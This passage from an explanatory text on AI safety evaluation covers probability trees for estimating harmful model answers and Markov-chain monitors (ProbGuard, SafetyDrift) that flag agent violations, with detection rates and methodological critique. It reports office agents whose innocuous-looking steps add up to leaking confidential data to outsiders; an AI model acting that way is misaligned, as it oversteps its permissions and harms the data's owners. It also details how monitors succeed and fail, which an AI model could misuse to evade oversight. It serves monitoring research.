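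The gap between these bounds can be wide. With α = 0.99, k = 2 and eight steps, settings that Kapoor and colleagues use, the tree has at most 256 branches. If two tokens always covered 99% of the probability, the tree would keep at least 0.99⁸, or about 92%. If the top two tokens covered only 80% at each step, it would keep about 17%. In that case, a low result shows only that the most likely continuations are mostly harmless. Eight tokens are also only a few words, so the judge has to decide from the opening of an answer.

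Kapoor and colleagues tested four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. When each model always chose its most likely next token, none gave a harmful answer. But the probability of harmful answers in the tree ranged from 0.002 to 0.211 across the models. The usual test covers only a single run, on which Reach(S) is false, so it can't distinguish the four models.

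To check whether the tree predicts real behaviour, they sampled 100 answers to each of 540 prompts per model and had a different model judge them. The rank correlation between the tree's probability and the share of harmful answers was between 0.53 and 0.73. The tree is therefore useful for ranking prompts by risk, but a rank correlation doesn't show that the tree's probabilities are accurate. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities.

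### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model also reads files, sends messages and runs programs, so the text is only part of its state. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes states that record the agent's task, memory and past tool use, with labels for facts such as whether the agent has exceeded its budget. Because researchers cannot build the full chain, they define a few coarse states and estimate the transition probabilities from records of what the agent did. The resulting chain approximates the agent's behaviour under its current policy, so they can use it to estimate P_π but not P_max or P_min.

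In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an expert chooses a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. In the paper's example, the robot left the state "in the kitchen with the stove off" 184 times, 31 of them by turning on the stove, which gives that transition a probability of 0.168. *ProbGuard* assigns a small positive probability to transitions that are possible but absent from the records, so that an accident isn't ruled out just because it was never recorded.

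While the agent runs, ProbGuard looks up its current state, obtains the probability of G ¬unsafe, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. In driving tests, the longest warning times were 15.84 seconds before a violation with no false alarms and 38.66 seconds at stricter thresholds, but typical warnings were shorter. In household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, but the agent completed only 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent outright reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed even fewer tasks.

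In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) study office agents whose steps each look harmless but together amount to a violation, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary to an outsider. They recorded 357 runs of an agent built on Claude Sonnet, on 40 simulated tasks. Each state combines the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. These states map to five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

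In Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain, the probability of ever reaching "violated" is 1 from every state, and they conclude that every agent left unsupervised will eventually violate safety. The probability is 1 because the chain has no state for finishing the task, "violated" is the only state the agent can't leave, and every other state has a route to it. Yet 171 of the 357 recorded runs ended without a violation. A "finished" state would have made Reach(S) informative without a time limit. They instead use a deadline and ask for the probability of a violation within five steps.

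The probability of reaching a violation within five steps depended heavily on the type of task. In research and communication tasks, it was 0.85 for an agent at "mild" risk and 0.97 for one at "elevated" risk. In system administration and debugging tasks, it was below 0.05 from every risk level. When all the tasks are pooled, the probability is higher from "mild" (0.46) than from "critical" (0.30), partly because the "mild" states come disproportionately from the riskier tasks.

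They then used a separate chain for each type of task to raise alarms in 72 new runs, 38 of which contained a violation:

| Method | Violations detected | False alarms in safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain for each type of task | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Language model judging each step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| The same, shown the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |

The alarms came an average of 3.7 steps before the violation. The samples are small, since 94.7% is 36 of 38 runs and 11.8% is 4 of 34.

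A much simpler rule, flagging every communication and data-handling task before the agent starts, would do about as well on these detection rates. It would catch 180 of the 186 runs with violations (97%) and raise false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), because all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. The chain may still be better at predicting *when* a violation will happen, but these detection rates don't show that it learned more than the type of task. The labels may also exaggerate the risk in communication tasks, because they are based on which tools the agent used and don't account for whether it removed the confidential parts of an email before sending it.

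Another problem with coarse states is that the next step may depend on history they leave out. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, a statistical test rejected the assumption that the next step depends only on the current state. Using only the current risk level, they predicted the next level correctly 75% of the time, compared with 82% using the last two levels and 84% using the last three. The extra history did not change the alarm's detection rates. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) argues that anyone who fits a Markov chain to agent runs should publish this kind of test with it, along with a check that the chain reproduces how long real runs take to reach their outcomes.
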